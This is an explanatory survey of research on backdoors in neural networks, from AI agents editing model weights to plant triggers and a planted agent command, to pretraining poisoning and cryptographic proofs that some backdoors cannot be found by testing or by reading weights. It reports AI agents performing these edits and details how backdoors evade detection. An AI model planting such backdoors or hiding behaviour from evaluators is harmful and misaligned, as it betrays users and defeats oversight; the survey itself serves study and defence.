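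| Qwen, original | 1.64% → 100% | 72.70% → 73.40% | 352,228 (0.07%) |
| Qwen, all weights trained on news | 0.94% → 100% | 94.79% → 94.50% | 119,300 (0.02%) |
| Qwen, trained on news with an adapter | 0.58% → 100% | 95.35% → 95.16% | 564,740 (0.11%) |

Six weights is very few, but the digit classifier is an unusually easy target. The corners of these images are almost always black, so the weights attached to those pixels probably have very little effect on ordinary inputs. Wang, Lu and Li caution that six might not be enough for another trigger or starting model.

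They then gave the same tasks to four more language models. All five editors succeeded on the digit classifier without reducing its clean accuracy, although the others changed between 913 and 8,475 weights. The harder targets separated them:

| Editor | ResNet-18: attack success rate | ResNet-18: clean accuracy | Qwen: attack success rate | Qwen: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 90.53% | 100% | 94.50% |
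| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 83.54% | 0.88% | 94.45% |
| Kimi-V3 | 100% | 85.83% | 0.94% | 80.73% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 69.47% | 3.45% | 75.52% |
| Tencent Hy4 | 1.29% | 91.60% | 0.99% | 94.75% |

Some of these edits would be useless to an attacker. DeepSeek's version of ResNet-18 responded to every trigger but also classified 24% of ordinary pictures of other things as airplanes, so its owner would soon notice. This edit changed fewer weights than any other successful edit of that network, so even a small edit can do obvious damage. On Qwen, Hy4 changed 11.3 million weights, nearly a hundred times as many as Astra, but failed to plant the behaviour.

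Wang, Lu and Li had no complete record of attempts, so they do not report a success rate per request. A 100% attack success rate describes one edited model, and Astra may have needed several requests to produce it. A failure in the table may be one bad attempt by an editor that sometimes succeeds. The test of Qwen was also narrow. The researchers took whichever of the four topics the model rated most likely, instead of letting it write an answer, and always put the trigger at the end of the story.

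### Invisible patterns in pictures

In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave the editors more help and a harder task. The targets were five vision-language models with up to 4.3 billion weights, which take a picture and a written instruction and reply in text or with a score. Three of the models screen pictures for unsafe content, and two answer questions about text in pictures, such as the date on a receipt. In the paper's scenario, an attacker edits a public model and uploads it, or alters one inside a company that uses it. Later, the attacker can submit pictures but can't change the written instruction.

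The editors were agents running Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2. They could not train the target model, but they could run it a few thousand times, and a separate program scored the versions they submitted. They also designed the trigger, a pattern too faint for people to see that changes each pixel by at most four steps out of 256.

With the trigger present, the screening models approved 93% to 100% of the pictures they would otherwise have flagged. This held for content rules the agents had not seen while editing. The other two models gave the planted answer, "1337", to 78% to 100% of questions, depending on the test. Scores on clean pictures changed by at most 0.02 on a scale of 0 to 1. The edits altered 0.0003% to 0.023% of the weights. The completed runs cost about $10 to $29 each. Anthropic's safety filters blocked one of the eight combinations of agent and target that Dabholkar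 and colleagues tried.

The 78% result came from one model on a collection of scanned receipts. The backdoor worked every time on receipts whose height was less than 1.5 times their width, but only 55% of the time on those whose height was two to three times their width. When the backdoor failed, the model still never returned the correct answer, only a garbled version of the planted one. The attack success rate therefore understates the damage here, though a user might well notice something wrong.

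### A command planted in an agent

A wrong label does harm only if someone acts on it, whereas the software around an AI agent runs the commands that its language model writes. In *Lazare, veni foras*, a paper from Microsoft, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) modified a model to write a fixed command when a chosen string appears in the user's request or later in the task. In their main tests, the command only printed a harmless message. They assumed that the attacker could alter the weights before deployment, as an employee or the uploader of a modified model could, but could not control the agent's software or instructions.

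The Lazarus method takes a few almost inactive units in the model's last layer and makes each one produce one token of the planted command. Seven units, out of more than 12,000 in that layer, were enough for Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. Each unit has a few thousand weights in each of three groups, so the edit changes roughly 0.001% of the model. The attack succeeded 98.8% of the time with 23 examples and 99.7% of the time with 2,405. The command never appeared in 2,169 test runs without the trigger.

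Larger models were harder to edit. On Qwen3.6-27B, an edit to six units succeeded 51.0% of the time with 23 examples and 83.7% with 2,393. *Lazare, veni foras* also reports success on Gemma-4-31B and calls the two larger models "equally vulnerable", but the figures for Qwen don't support that second claim.

Zeng and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why so few units can be enough. They prove that P edited units can produce a response of P tokens if certain conditions hold. The most important is that the model's internal numbers at each step of the response differ clearly from those on ordinary text and at the other steps. They then limit the side effects. Suppose that switching off the chosen units changes the model's predictions on ordinary text by an average of κ, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. After the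 edit, the average difference between the old and new predictions is at most

√(κ/2) + ε

where ε can be as small as the attacker likes. In two of the models, Zeng and colleagues could switch off 128 units and keep κ below 0.001. This makes the first term about 0.022, so the probability of any particular next token would change by about two percentage points at most, on average. But the guarantee applies only to the ordinary inputs that the attacker took into account when choosing the weights.

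The edit taken directly from the proof substantially changed the model's output on ordinary text. On the 8-billion-weight model, with the trigger appearing during the task, the KL divergence from the original was 2.82. Zeng and colleagues reduced this to 0.0022 by briefly training the edited weights while keeping all the others fixed. The success rates above come from this refined version, so they depend on a small amount of training.

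The refined edits did little measurable harm to ordinary performance. On two sets of competition mathematics problems, Qwen's score with one attempt per problem fell by 0 to 4 percentage points, and the share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts fell by 3 to 7 points. On a test of computer tasks, the original model solved 41 of 88 and each of the two edited versions solved 37. With only one attempt per task, that difference could easily be chance, but it could also be a real decline.

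Zeng and colleagues measured the success rates indirectly, using recordings of earlier runs to check whether the edited model predicted each token of the command when given the correct tokens before it. They say that tests with agents acting freely would help show whether the results extend to a complete attack. The command's exact wording also matters, because different agent programs accept commands in different formats. When they trained one edit of Qwen to handle many formats, it succeeded 26% and 75% of the time on two agents whose formats were included in the training, and 40% of the time on a third whose format was new.

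### What editing adds to poisoning

An attacker who poisons a model's initial training text may need very few documents. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to make the model write gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, which would have made large models much harder to poison.

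But gibberish is a very simple behaviour. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a harmful command by poisoning 0.1% of the initial training text, then used clean data to turn the models into agents. Their largest model, with 4 billion weights, produced the command for 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, but for 10.5% when it was a rare string of symbols. They counted a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts worked, so the rate per attempt is lower. Some attacks still succeeded when the poison was 0.0005% of the text, or about 500,000 tokens, which is not much more than in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used.

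A backdoor planted by poisoning the training data has to survive whatever training the developer does afterwards, and the attacker can't check on its progress. Someone who edits a finished model can test the backdoor and try again before releasing the model. Checks on the training data won't find this kind of backdoor, because the data was clean.

Anyone who has the weights could also train a backdoor into them, as ProjectDiscovery did. In Wang, Lu and Li's comparison, poisoned training worked about as well as Astra's edits. Its attack success rate was 99.82% on the digit classifier, 94.58% on ResNet-18 and 100% on Qwen, with similar clean accuracy, but it changed more than 90% of the weights each time. For an attacker who has the weights, editing mainly reduces the data, time and skill required. The reduction in skill may matter most. Hong and colleagues were experts working out a new method,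 whereas the editors in the 2026 experiments were commercial language models following written instructions. Zeng and colleagues say that an AI agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.5, autonomously discovered the central idea of Lazarus in February 2026.

Unlike poisoning, editing a public model requires an outsider to persuade people to download the altered copy, and anyone who compares that copy with the publisher's original will see that they differ. The attack is still practical. Zeng and colleagues describe a 2023 demonstration in which the company Mithril Security edited GPT-J to state a particular falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face. The edited model still performed normally on standard tests. An employee who edits the weights before release avoids both problems, because the altered copy is then the official one.

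### How complicated the planted programs are

Nearly all the backdoors in these experiments give a fixed response if the trigger is present. The response is one label in the image classifiers and a short piece of text in Lazarus and some of the vision-language models.

A few of these edits instead produce a general change in behaviour. One of BadEdit's backdoors makes the model negative about any topic, and Zeng and colleagues cite three other methods that make a language model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. The replies can be long and varied, but the model produces them with abilities it already had, and the edit only switches the behaviour on.

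The mechanism that writes a fixed text is the most program-like. In Lazarus and in two of the models that Dabholkar and colleagues targeted, each edited unit must respond only when the trigger is present and the model has reached the right place in the response. This is the logical "and" from the previous section, repeated once per token. The mechanism produces a sequence, but it doesn't calculate anything from the input or choose between different responses. Longer responses need more units, and Zeng and colleagues note that the knowledge-editing approach loses exact control of the wording as the planted text gets longer.

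Hong and colleagues argue that an attacker could build any behaviour out of logical units like these. That is true of an empty network, but in trained networks they planted only a single trigger with a single label. Sah's arithmetic circuits are better evidence that multi-step logic can work inside a trained language model, although they needed a visibly wider model. None of the backdoor experiments tested whether such logic can fit into a model's existing units.

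An attacker may not need a large edit. Zeng and colleagues point out that a short command can download and run a program of any length, so the possible damage depends on what the agent is allowed to do and hardly at all on the size of the edit. One of the Mythos agents similarly edited only part of a screening model. It made the part that processes pictures behave as if a picture containing the trigger were plain grey, and the rest of the model, which was unchanged, then judged the picture safe.

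The size of the models is a more serious limit on the evidence. Only Astra succeeded on a language model without running it, and that model had half a billion weights and only had to choose between four labels. Agents that could run the target and see scores succeeded on a model with 4.3 billion. The experiments on models with 27 and 31 billion weights used a specialised method with some training, which was clearly less reliable at 27 billion than at 8 billion. That drop may have more to do with Qwen3.6-27B than with size, since two models from different families are not enough to establish a trend and more examples helped a good deal. These experiments show that a single trigger with a fixed response can be very reliable in models of up to 8 billion weights, but none of them tested frontier models, which are many times larger than the largest model used.

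## Backdoors that testing cannot find

Every backdoor in the previous section responds to a fixed word, string or pattern. As the loan example showed, random tests usually miss a rare trigger. If a share ε of the test inputs contains it, a tester needs 1/ε of them on average to set off the backdoor once. To be 95% sure of setting it off, the tester needs about

ln(20)/ε ≈ 3/ε

inputs. For a trigger in one input out of 1,000, Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, puts this at 2,996 tests, or 4,606 for 99% certainty. For the one-in-a-billion trigger in the loan example, 95% certainty takes three billion.

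Choosing each test based on earlier results doesn't necessarily help. Srivastava considers triggers scattered at random over all possible inputs and shows that m tests, however the tester chooses them, have at most an mε chance of hitting one. Until a test hits a trigger, the backdoored model's outputs are identical to a clean model's, so they don't help the tester choose the next test.

Three billion tests is more than a bank would normally run, but a computer could easily run them. An attacker can use cryptography to make triggers so rare that no computer could find one by chance. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no cleverer way of testing would do better.

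### The distinguishing game

Such a proof needs an exact definition of finding a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues take theirs from cryptography, where researchers often define security as a game. Somebody trains one model honestly and another with a backdoor, then gives one of the two to a tester, D, without saying which. D examines the model and answers 1 for "backdoored" or 0 for "clean". D's advantage is

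|Pr[D(clean) = 1] − Pr[D(backdoored) = 1]|

A tester that flags 90% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones (its false positive rate) has an advantage of 0.85. If each model it receives is equally likely to be backdoored or clean, the tester will be right 92.5% of the time. A tester that flags every model never misses a backdoor, but its advantage is zero because it flags clean models just as often.

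A backdoor is black-box undetectable if every efficient tester that can only run the model has a negligible advantage. Both "efficient" and "negligible" are defined in terms of the security parameter n, which is roughly the length of the secret key. An efficient tester's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. A negligible advantage shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every higher power of 1/n as n grows. An attacker can therefore bring every efficient tester's advantage closer to zero by lengthening the key, which takes only modest extra computation.

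This definition compares the suspect model with honestly trained ones, so it doesn't require the model to be good. If honest training produces a classifier that wrongly refuses some applicants, a backdoored classifier that refuses the same people still meets the definition. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a weaker kind of undetectability for a buyer who sees only averages, such as overall accuracy. The bank was in that position when it checked Snoogle's classifier on held-out cases.

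### Digital signatures

The proof relies on digital signatures, the same tool that publishers use to vouch for their model files. A signature scheme consists of three procedures:

- Key generation produces a secret signing key and a matching verification key, which anyone may have.
- Signing takes the signing key and a message and produces a signature, a string of bits that depends on both.
- Verification takes the verification key, a message and a signature, and accepts or rejects the signature.

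A digital signature is valid only for the message it was made for, unlike a handwritten signature, which a forger can copy from one document to another because it looks much the same on each.

The scheme is secure if nobody without the signing key can efficiently produce a new message and signature that pass verification, except with negligible probability. This must hold even for a forger who has the verification key and has already obtained valid signatures on any number of messages they chose. Goldwasser and colleagues use a slightly stronger version, in which the forger also can't produce a second valid signature for a message that already has one.

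Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* explains that any one-way function is enough to build a secure signature scheme. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers is probably an example, since recovering the primes from the product seems to be very hard. The existence of one-way functions is an unproven hardness assumption, but nearly all of modern cryptography needs it too. A defender can't reasonably hope that the assumption is false, because most of the defender's own security would then fail.

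### Why finding the backdoor means forging a signature

Goldwasser and colleagues treat each input as having three parts: the main content w, one bit y that stands for a decision, and a stretch of unimportant bits σ that is long enough to hold a signature. Let h be the honest classifier. The backdoored classifier, h̃, works as follows:

| Input | Output of h̃(w, y, σ) |
|---|---|
| σ is a valid signature on (w, y) | the decision y |
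| anything else | h(w, y, σ), the honest answer |

The model contains only the verification key, while Snoogle keeps the signing key as its backdoor key. To alter an application, Snoogle chooses the decision, signs the application and writes the signature into the unimportant bits. This changes at most n + 1 bits, where n is the length of the signature.

Now suppose that a tester D examines h and h̃ in turn, making the same random choices each time. As long as no test input contains a valid signature, both models give identical answers, so D makes the same tests and reaches the same verdict. The verdicts can differ only if D submits a valid signature at some point, so

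D's advantage ≤ Pr[D submits a valid signature]

But D doesn't have the signing key. If the probability on the right were more than negligible, anybody could forge signatures by running D and picking out the test input that passes verification. A secure scheme rules this out, so D's advantage must be negligible.

The argument holds however D chooses its tests, so it covers methods that nobody has invented yet. It also applies to any training procedure, since h can be any classifier. Finally, it implies that the backdoor has practically no effect on clean accuracy, because if ordinary data contained valid signatures at any noticeable rate, an attacker could forge them by drawing random examples.

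The signature backdoor is also non-replicable, which means that seeing doctored inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. If the bank catches fifty of Snoogle's customers, it still can't doctor a fifty-first application without forging a signature, because each signature is valid for only one application. The formal definition compares two people who both have the model, one of whom can also request doctored versions of any inputs. The backdoor is non-replicable if these requests give that person only a negligibly better chance of producing a new doctored input.

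The definition has to be a comparison because nearly all classifiers have some adversarial examples, small changes to an input that flip the answer even without a backdoor. A bank's honest classifier probably has them too. A backdoor still gives Snoogle an advantage because it works on every application and only the holder of the key can use it, whereas anyone might find a natural adversarial example. Goldwasser and colleagues also point out that the backdoor would exist even if the honest training method had eliminated natural adversarial examples completely.

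A trigger can be extremely rare and still be replicable. Goldwasser and colleagues first describe a simpler backdoor that opens when n yes-or-no properties of the input all match a secret pattern. Any given input matches with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so random testing has almost no chance of finding this backdoor either. But somebody who collects enough doctored inputs can work out the pattern and use the backdoor on any other input.

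Doctored inputs do show that something is wrong with the classifier. Nearly all inputs very similar to a doctored one get the ordinary answer, according to *Backdoors in ML Models* (Choi and Wu, 2026), the notes of an MIT lecture by Vinod Vaikuntanathan, one of Goldwasser's co-authors. A bank that found a suspicious application could change a digit or two and see the approval become a rejection. It could then stop using the classifier, but it still couldn't predict what the next doctored application would look like.

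### What the theorem leaves open

Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the signature check or claim that the weights look clean. Choi and Wu say that someone with the weights could inspect the check. Michael Kim, one of Goldwasser's co-authors, told Quanta Magazine that it might be a separate piece of code attached to the network. It can also be built from ordinary units. For some signature schemes, the check fits into four layers, so a network that already has at least four would need extra units but no extra layers.

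Even a person who has found the check can't use it, because the verification key inside the model can only recognise signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues state this as a separate guarantee: without the backdoor key, no efficient procedure can find a single input on which the two models differ, even with all the weights. The inspector can, however, delete the check, or alter the model so that the hidden branch is always open and see what it does. (Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box undetectable backdoors for simple networks work differently.)

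The proof requires an input with room for a signature. Ed25519, a common scheme, has 64-byte signatures, about as long as a line of text. A photograph can easily hold that much, but it would be hard to fit into a loan form with five short fields without making the form look odd.

The game also limits the tester to seeing the model's answers. In practice, a tester may also see how long the model takes to answer, and a signature check adds to that time.

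### A billion tests a second

Suppose a defender can run a billion tests per second for a year. The total is

10⁹ × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 3 × 10¹⁶ ≈ 2⁵⁵

If the backdoor opens for a single secret key of 128 bits, there are 2¹²⁸ possibilities, and the defender's chance of finding the right one is

2⁵⁵ / 2¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁷³

or about one in 10²². A million such defenders working together would have a chance of about one in 10¹⁶. To have an even chance, a single defender would need 2⁷² years, which is hundreds of billions of times the age of the universe. The attacker could cancel out a doubling of the defender's speed by adding one bit to the key.

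This calculation assumes blind guessing, but a real forger would look for a weakness in the signature scheme. Cryptographers therefore rate a scheme by the best attack they know. Ed25519 signatures have 512 bits, but the best known attack on an ordinary computer takes very roughly 2¹²⁸ steps, so guessing a 128-bit key is a fair comparison. If somebody found a much faster attack, the guarantee for backdoors built on that scheme would no longer hold.

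### Unelicitable backdoors

Developers often look for bad behaviour in a language model by trying to provoke it, and some then train the model not to respond that way. The LessWrong post *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* quotes a thought experiment in which this fails. A model behaves well unless its input contains the solution to a cryptographic puzzle, such as the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge. An examiner who understood the model perfectly would know what makes it misbehave, but couldn't demonstrate the misbehaviour without factoring the number.

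At the NeurIPS conference in 2024, Andis Draguns and colleagues presented backdoors of this kind for transformers. They called them unelicitable, meaning that a defender can't set off the backdoor even with full access to the weights. Whether the defender can tell that a backdoor exists is a separate matter:

| What the defender faces | Can the defender tell that there is a backdoor? | Can the defender set it off? |
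|---|---|---|
| A fixed trigger, such as a rare word | Sometimes | Yes, once somebody finds the trigger |
| A signature check, with black-box access | No | No |
| A signature check, with white-box access | Yes, if the defender recognises the check | No |

Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic circuits directly into transformer weights, much as the compilers described earlier build sorting or arithmetic. The idea had been a theorem about classifiers, and they applied it to the kind of network that language models use. Their experiments also gave evidence that the backdoors could withstand the leading countermeasures of the time, including further training to disturb the weights.

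They acknowledge that a defender with the weights may be able to detect the backdoors, though some earlier designs are easier to detect. Once a defender finds such a circuit, the cryptography does not prevent them from removing it. Sah's much simpler arithmetic circuits needed visible extra width to work inside a trained language model, and a cryptographic check has far more steps, all of which must be computed exactly. It is therefore still worthwhile to compare a model's dimensions with the published ones.

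Draguns and colleagues' result matters most to people who rely on trying to provoke bad behaviour from a model before its release. If they fail, that is decent evidence that the model has no crude backdoor, but practically no evidence that it has no unelicitable one, however skilled the testers are.

### A signature check beside an image classifier

The signature construction began as pure theory. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, tried it on image classifiers. They left the network unchanged and placed a separate signature checker beside it. The attacker hides a message and its signature in tiny changes to the pixels. If the signature is valid, the checker changes the network's answer to a wrong class.

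The network correctly classified 92.26% of unaltered pictures from CIFAR-10 and 80.11% from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A valid signature reduced accuracy to 0.80% and 1.03%. The backdoor did not activate if even one pixel of the hidden data was out of place. Resizing or compressing a picture would probably disable the trigger in this version, but defenders shouldn't count on that, because Goldwasser and colleagues say a modified design could tolerate small disturbances.

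The checker slowed the network down because it has to look for a signature in every picture. Ngo and colleagues tested two kinds of signature, and extracting the longer kind took up to 25.8 times as long as an ordinary classification. Anyone who knew how fast the network should be would notice the delay. The slowdown was proportionally smaller for larger networks, and Ngo and colleagues expect that better engineering would reduce it.

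The checker is separate from the network, so strictly speaking this program is not in the weights. Someone who lists the model's components will see it, but the weights alone are those of an ordinary classifier.

Ngo and colleagues also used this mechanism to protect a model's owner. To watermark a model, the owner prepares 100 pictures with deliberately wrong labels, and the model gives those labels only when it also receives the owner's signatures. An auditor can use this to confirm who made the model. For authentication, the model gives useful answers only to customers with a valid key. To trace leaks, the owner gives each customer a copy with its own set of secret labels, so the owner can tell whose copy was leaked.

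| Use | What the figures measure | Right key, signatures or labels (CIFAR-10 / ImageNet) | Wrong ones (CIFAR-10 / ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Agreement with the owner's labels | 100% / 100% | 14% / 0% |
| Authentication | Ordinary accuracy | 92.26% / 80.11% | 9.91% / 0.09% |
| Leak tracing | Agreement with one customer's labels | 100% / 100% | 10.04% / 0.10% on average |

In the leak-tracing test with 100 simulated customers, no copy matched another customer's labels more than 23% of the time on CIFAR-10 or 2% on ImageNet, so there was little danger of accusing the wrong customer.

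These protections work only while other people are limited to black-box access, as Ngo and colleagues acknowledge. This is a serious weakness for the watermark, because the thief in their scenario obtains the model through malware or an insider, and so would presumably have the file and could remove the separate checker. Even without the file, someone could train an imitation on the model's answers, and the imitation would not inherit the watermark. The attack is more robust than the defence because a customer, unlike a thief, has no reason to look for a checker.

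### Ordinary triggers have no such guarantee

Most published backdoors use much simpler triggers. For language models, *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists rare words, inserted sentences, altered characters, and particular styles or sentence structures. Some attacks need two or more words to appear together, which makes accidental activation much less likely, according to *Lethe* (2025). Others respond to a topic, such as a named politician. Ordinary testing may well set off a topic trigger, but the tester still has to notice that the answer is slanted.

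Short triggers are within reach of a plain search. One small language model that Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, examined has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. The number of possible triggers grows quickly with length:

| Length of trigger | Possible triggers | Time at a billion tests per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 49,152 | under a millisecond |
| 2 tokens | 2.4 billion | about 2 seconds |
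| 3 tokens | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | about 33 hours |
| 4 tokens | 5.8 × 10¹⁸ | about 185 years |

No one can run a language model a billion times a second, so a real search would take much longer. There are more possible nine-token strings than 128-bit keys, so blind guessing will never find one chosen at random.

But length alone doesn't give a fixed trigger the protection of a signature. A backdoor learned from poisoned data often responds to fragments of its trigger, as Microsoft found, which allows a defender to search piece by piece. If each correct token of a four-token trigger produced some visible sign, the defender would need at most about 200,000 tests instead of 5.8 × 10¹⁸. With a signature check, an input that is almost right gets the same answer as one that is completely wrong. (Several methods of reconstructing triggers exploit such partial responses.)

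A fixed trigger can also leave traces in the weights. Khilar recovered part of the trigger phrase from the weights alone for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. The method failed completely against some attackers who had prepared for it, so attackers can hide an ordinary phrase, but there is no proof that a later method won't find it.

Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only poison the training data can't get the cryptographic guarantee. Suppose the attacker has a secret rule that decides which inputs are triggers, and the rule affects training only through the labels on poisoned examples. If training produces a working backdoor, it has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard for any efficient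 procedure to learn, the attacker's training won't produce a working backdoor.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two rules that each depended on a secret key. When the key was a single secret position in the text, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together. Both stayed at chance when the key made the rule as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem.

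Kaneko's theorem assumes that the defender has a representative set of triggered inputs, but real defenders usually have none before the first incident. The theorem also doesn't cover an attacker who writes the weights directly, as Draguns and colleagues did. The hand-edited backdoors in the previous section lack the cryptographic guarantee because of the triggers their makers chose, not because weight editing rules it out.

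## Backdoors that reading the weights cannot find

An inspector who can see the weights can recognise a signature check, because honest training would not produce one. A better-hidden backdoor would leave weights that look ordinary even to someone who knows exactly how such backdoors work but doesn't have the key. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this is possible for some very simple networks. Three later theorems extend the idea to other kinds of model, though each has some drawback.

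### What counts as a clean model

The proofs use the distinguishing game from the previous section, but the tester D now receives the model's full description, including every weight and the training data. A backdoor is white-box undetectable if D's advantage is still close to zero.

In the black-box game, Snoogle could take one honest classifier and build a backdoored copy that gave the same answers on every input anyone could find. A tester who had both weight files would see that they differ, so in the white-box game the clean model has to be drawn at random from a large set of backdoor-free models, called the clean reference. Honest training supplies such a set because it starts from random numbers and gives different weights every time. A backdoored model is well hidden if a tester can't tell it from a random draw from this set.

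Every theorem of this kind needs a reference set of clean models, because a test that uses only the weights has to judge whether they are more typical of backdoored models or of clean ones. If the proof's clean models are unlike any that a defender would receive, the defender's task may be easier than the one the proof shows to be hard.

Undetectability also comes in two strengths. It is computational if every efficient test fails, although a very slow one might succeed. Suppose the only trace of a backdoor is a faint pattern in 30 of each unit's 1,000 weights, in the same 30 places every time. A tester who knew the places might see the pattern easily, but there are about 10⁵⁷ ways to choose them, too many to try one by one. Such a guarantee depends on a hardness assumption, because somebody might find a faster method.

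Undetectability is statistical if every test fails, however long it runs, because the sets of clean and backdoored models barely differ. Total variation distance measures this difference and equals the largest advantage any test can have. If the distance is 0.1 and a model is equally likely to be clean or backdoored, even a tester with unlimited computing power will be right at most 55% of the time.

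### A secret direction in random weights

Goldwasser and colleagues gave their main white-box proof for random Fourier features, a method that dates from 2007. The network has one hidden layer. The method draws that layer's weights at random from a bell curve and never changes them. Training only decides how much each unit counts towards the final decision. Each unit computes

cos(2π(g · x + b))

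where x is the input, g is the unit's list of random weights, g · x is the sum of their products and b is a random constant. If the weighted sum of all the units is positive, the classifier approves the loan.

A cosine changes sign whenever g · x grows by a half:

cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt)

Snoogle chooses a secret change k to the input and draws each unit's random weights g so that g · k is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to any application then reverses the sign of every unit's output, and therefore of their sum, which turns a refusal into an approval without any part of the network checking for a trigger.

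The natural clean reference here is the set of networks that the same method produces from the same data when nobody has tampered with the random numbers. Snoogle tampers only with those numbers and otherwise follows the method. If a bank demanded proof that Snoogle ran the agreed program on the agreed data, that proof would not rule out the backdoor unless it also covered the random numbers.

In two dimensions, a plot of the doctored weights would show parallel stripes. With hundreds of inputs, the weights look like a shapeless cloud from every direction except the secret one. Researchers call this pattern "Gaussian pancakes", and the problem of detecting it is known as continuous learning with errors (CLWE). Joan Bruna and colleagues showed in 2021 that an efficient solution to CLWE would also solve hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One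 such problem is to find a nearly shortest step from one grid point to another. Much of the newest cryptography relies on lattice problems being hard.

The computational guarantee covers every efficient test, but only for a network with a single hidden layer of untrained random weights. This backdoor is also easier to copy than the signature backdoor. Snoogle adds the same k to every input it doctors, so anyone who obtains an application before and after doctoring can subtract one from the other to recover k and use it. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) points out that the repeated change might also show up in a log of past inputs, even though the backdoor can't be detected from the weights.

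Collins and colleagues built the backdoor with ordinary numerical software. In their main example, the backdoored network had an accuracy of 68.8% on unmodified inputs, compared with 68.4% for a clean network. The real key reversed 87% of decisions at first, and 99.8% after they changed the construction to fit the conditions of the proof more closely. A random fake key reversed about half. Six standard statistical tests, three on the weights and three on the network's behaviour, found no significant difference from a clean network.

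That shows the construction works, but it is weak evidence that the construction hides the backdoor. The networks had at most 128 inputs, and Collins and colleagues say they did not choose the sizes to make the underlying problem hard. In the main example, the secret involved 10 of 64 inputs. A computer could go through all of the roughly 150 billion ways to choose 10 inputs from 64, though it would still have to look for the direction within each choice.

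*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) makes a more basic criticism. It measures a backdoor's strength by how much more its owner can do than an efficient outsider who has the weights but not the key. A strength below one means that the key is worthless, because outsiders can do better without it. Bogdanov and colleagues report that the CLWE construction has a strength below one, an observation they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, although Goldwasser and colleagues had noted that their backdoor needs much smaller changes to the input than naturally occurring adversarial examples do. The bank still couldn't tell whether Snoogle had tampered with such a classifier, but it would have good reason not to use the classifier anyway, since strangers could fool it too.

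Goldwasser and colleagues also outline a backdoor for a network with one layer of random ReLU units. The weights vary slightly more along a secret direction than along any other, and the trigger pushes the input in that direction. Hiding the backdoor relies on the difficulty of a different problem, Sparse PCA, and the guarantee is weaker. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) explains that the tester's advantage shrinks towards zero as the network grows, but not fast enough to be cryptographically negligible.

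### Obfuscated networks

In 2024 Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to a much broader class of networks, including language models. They used indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program without changing what it computes. If two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, nobody can efficiently work out which one a scrambled version came from. According to Eggen and colleagues, the construction converts a network into a circuit of logical operations, embeds a cryptographic backdoor in it and converts the circuit back into a network.

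Scrambling alone would not be enough to prove a backdoor undetectable, as Goldwasser and colleagues had already observed. The guarantee covers only programs that give the same output on every input, and a backdoored model differs from a clean one whenever the trigger appears. Kalavasis and colleagues needed further cryptography and an unusual clean model for comparison. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that even the honest models in this theorem must contain obfuscated circuits.

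Developers do not release models that contain obfuscated circuits, so a defender who found one in a downloaded network could refuse the model even though they could not tell whether the circuit held a backdoor. The construction is also far too inefficient to use. Cryptographers have good reasons to believe that this kind of obfuscation is possible, but nobody has made it practical. Kalavasis and colleagues did not demonstrate their backdoor on a real network.

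### Noise added to a trained image classifier

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) was the first paper to prove white-box undetectability for image classifiers of a kind used in practice. The attacker starts with a trained model and alters some of the weights in its final layers, where every unit is connected to every unit in the previous layer. The alteration combines random noise with a faint signal along a secret direction that involves only a few of the layer's inputs. The trigger is a small change to the picture that shifts the model's internal values along that direction, which causes the altered layers to produce the attacker's chosen label.

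The clean reference is the original model with the noise but without the signal. Telling the two apart is a Sparse PCA problem, in which a tester receives many rows of random numbers and has to decide between two possibilities:

clean: every row comes from N(0, I)

backdoored: every row comes from N(0, I + θvvᵀ)

N(0, I) is a bell curve that spreads equally in all directions. In the second case, the rows spread a little more along v, a secret direction with only a few non-zero entries, and θ measures how much more.

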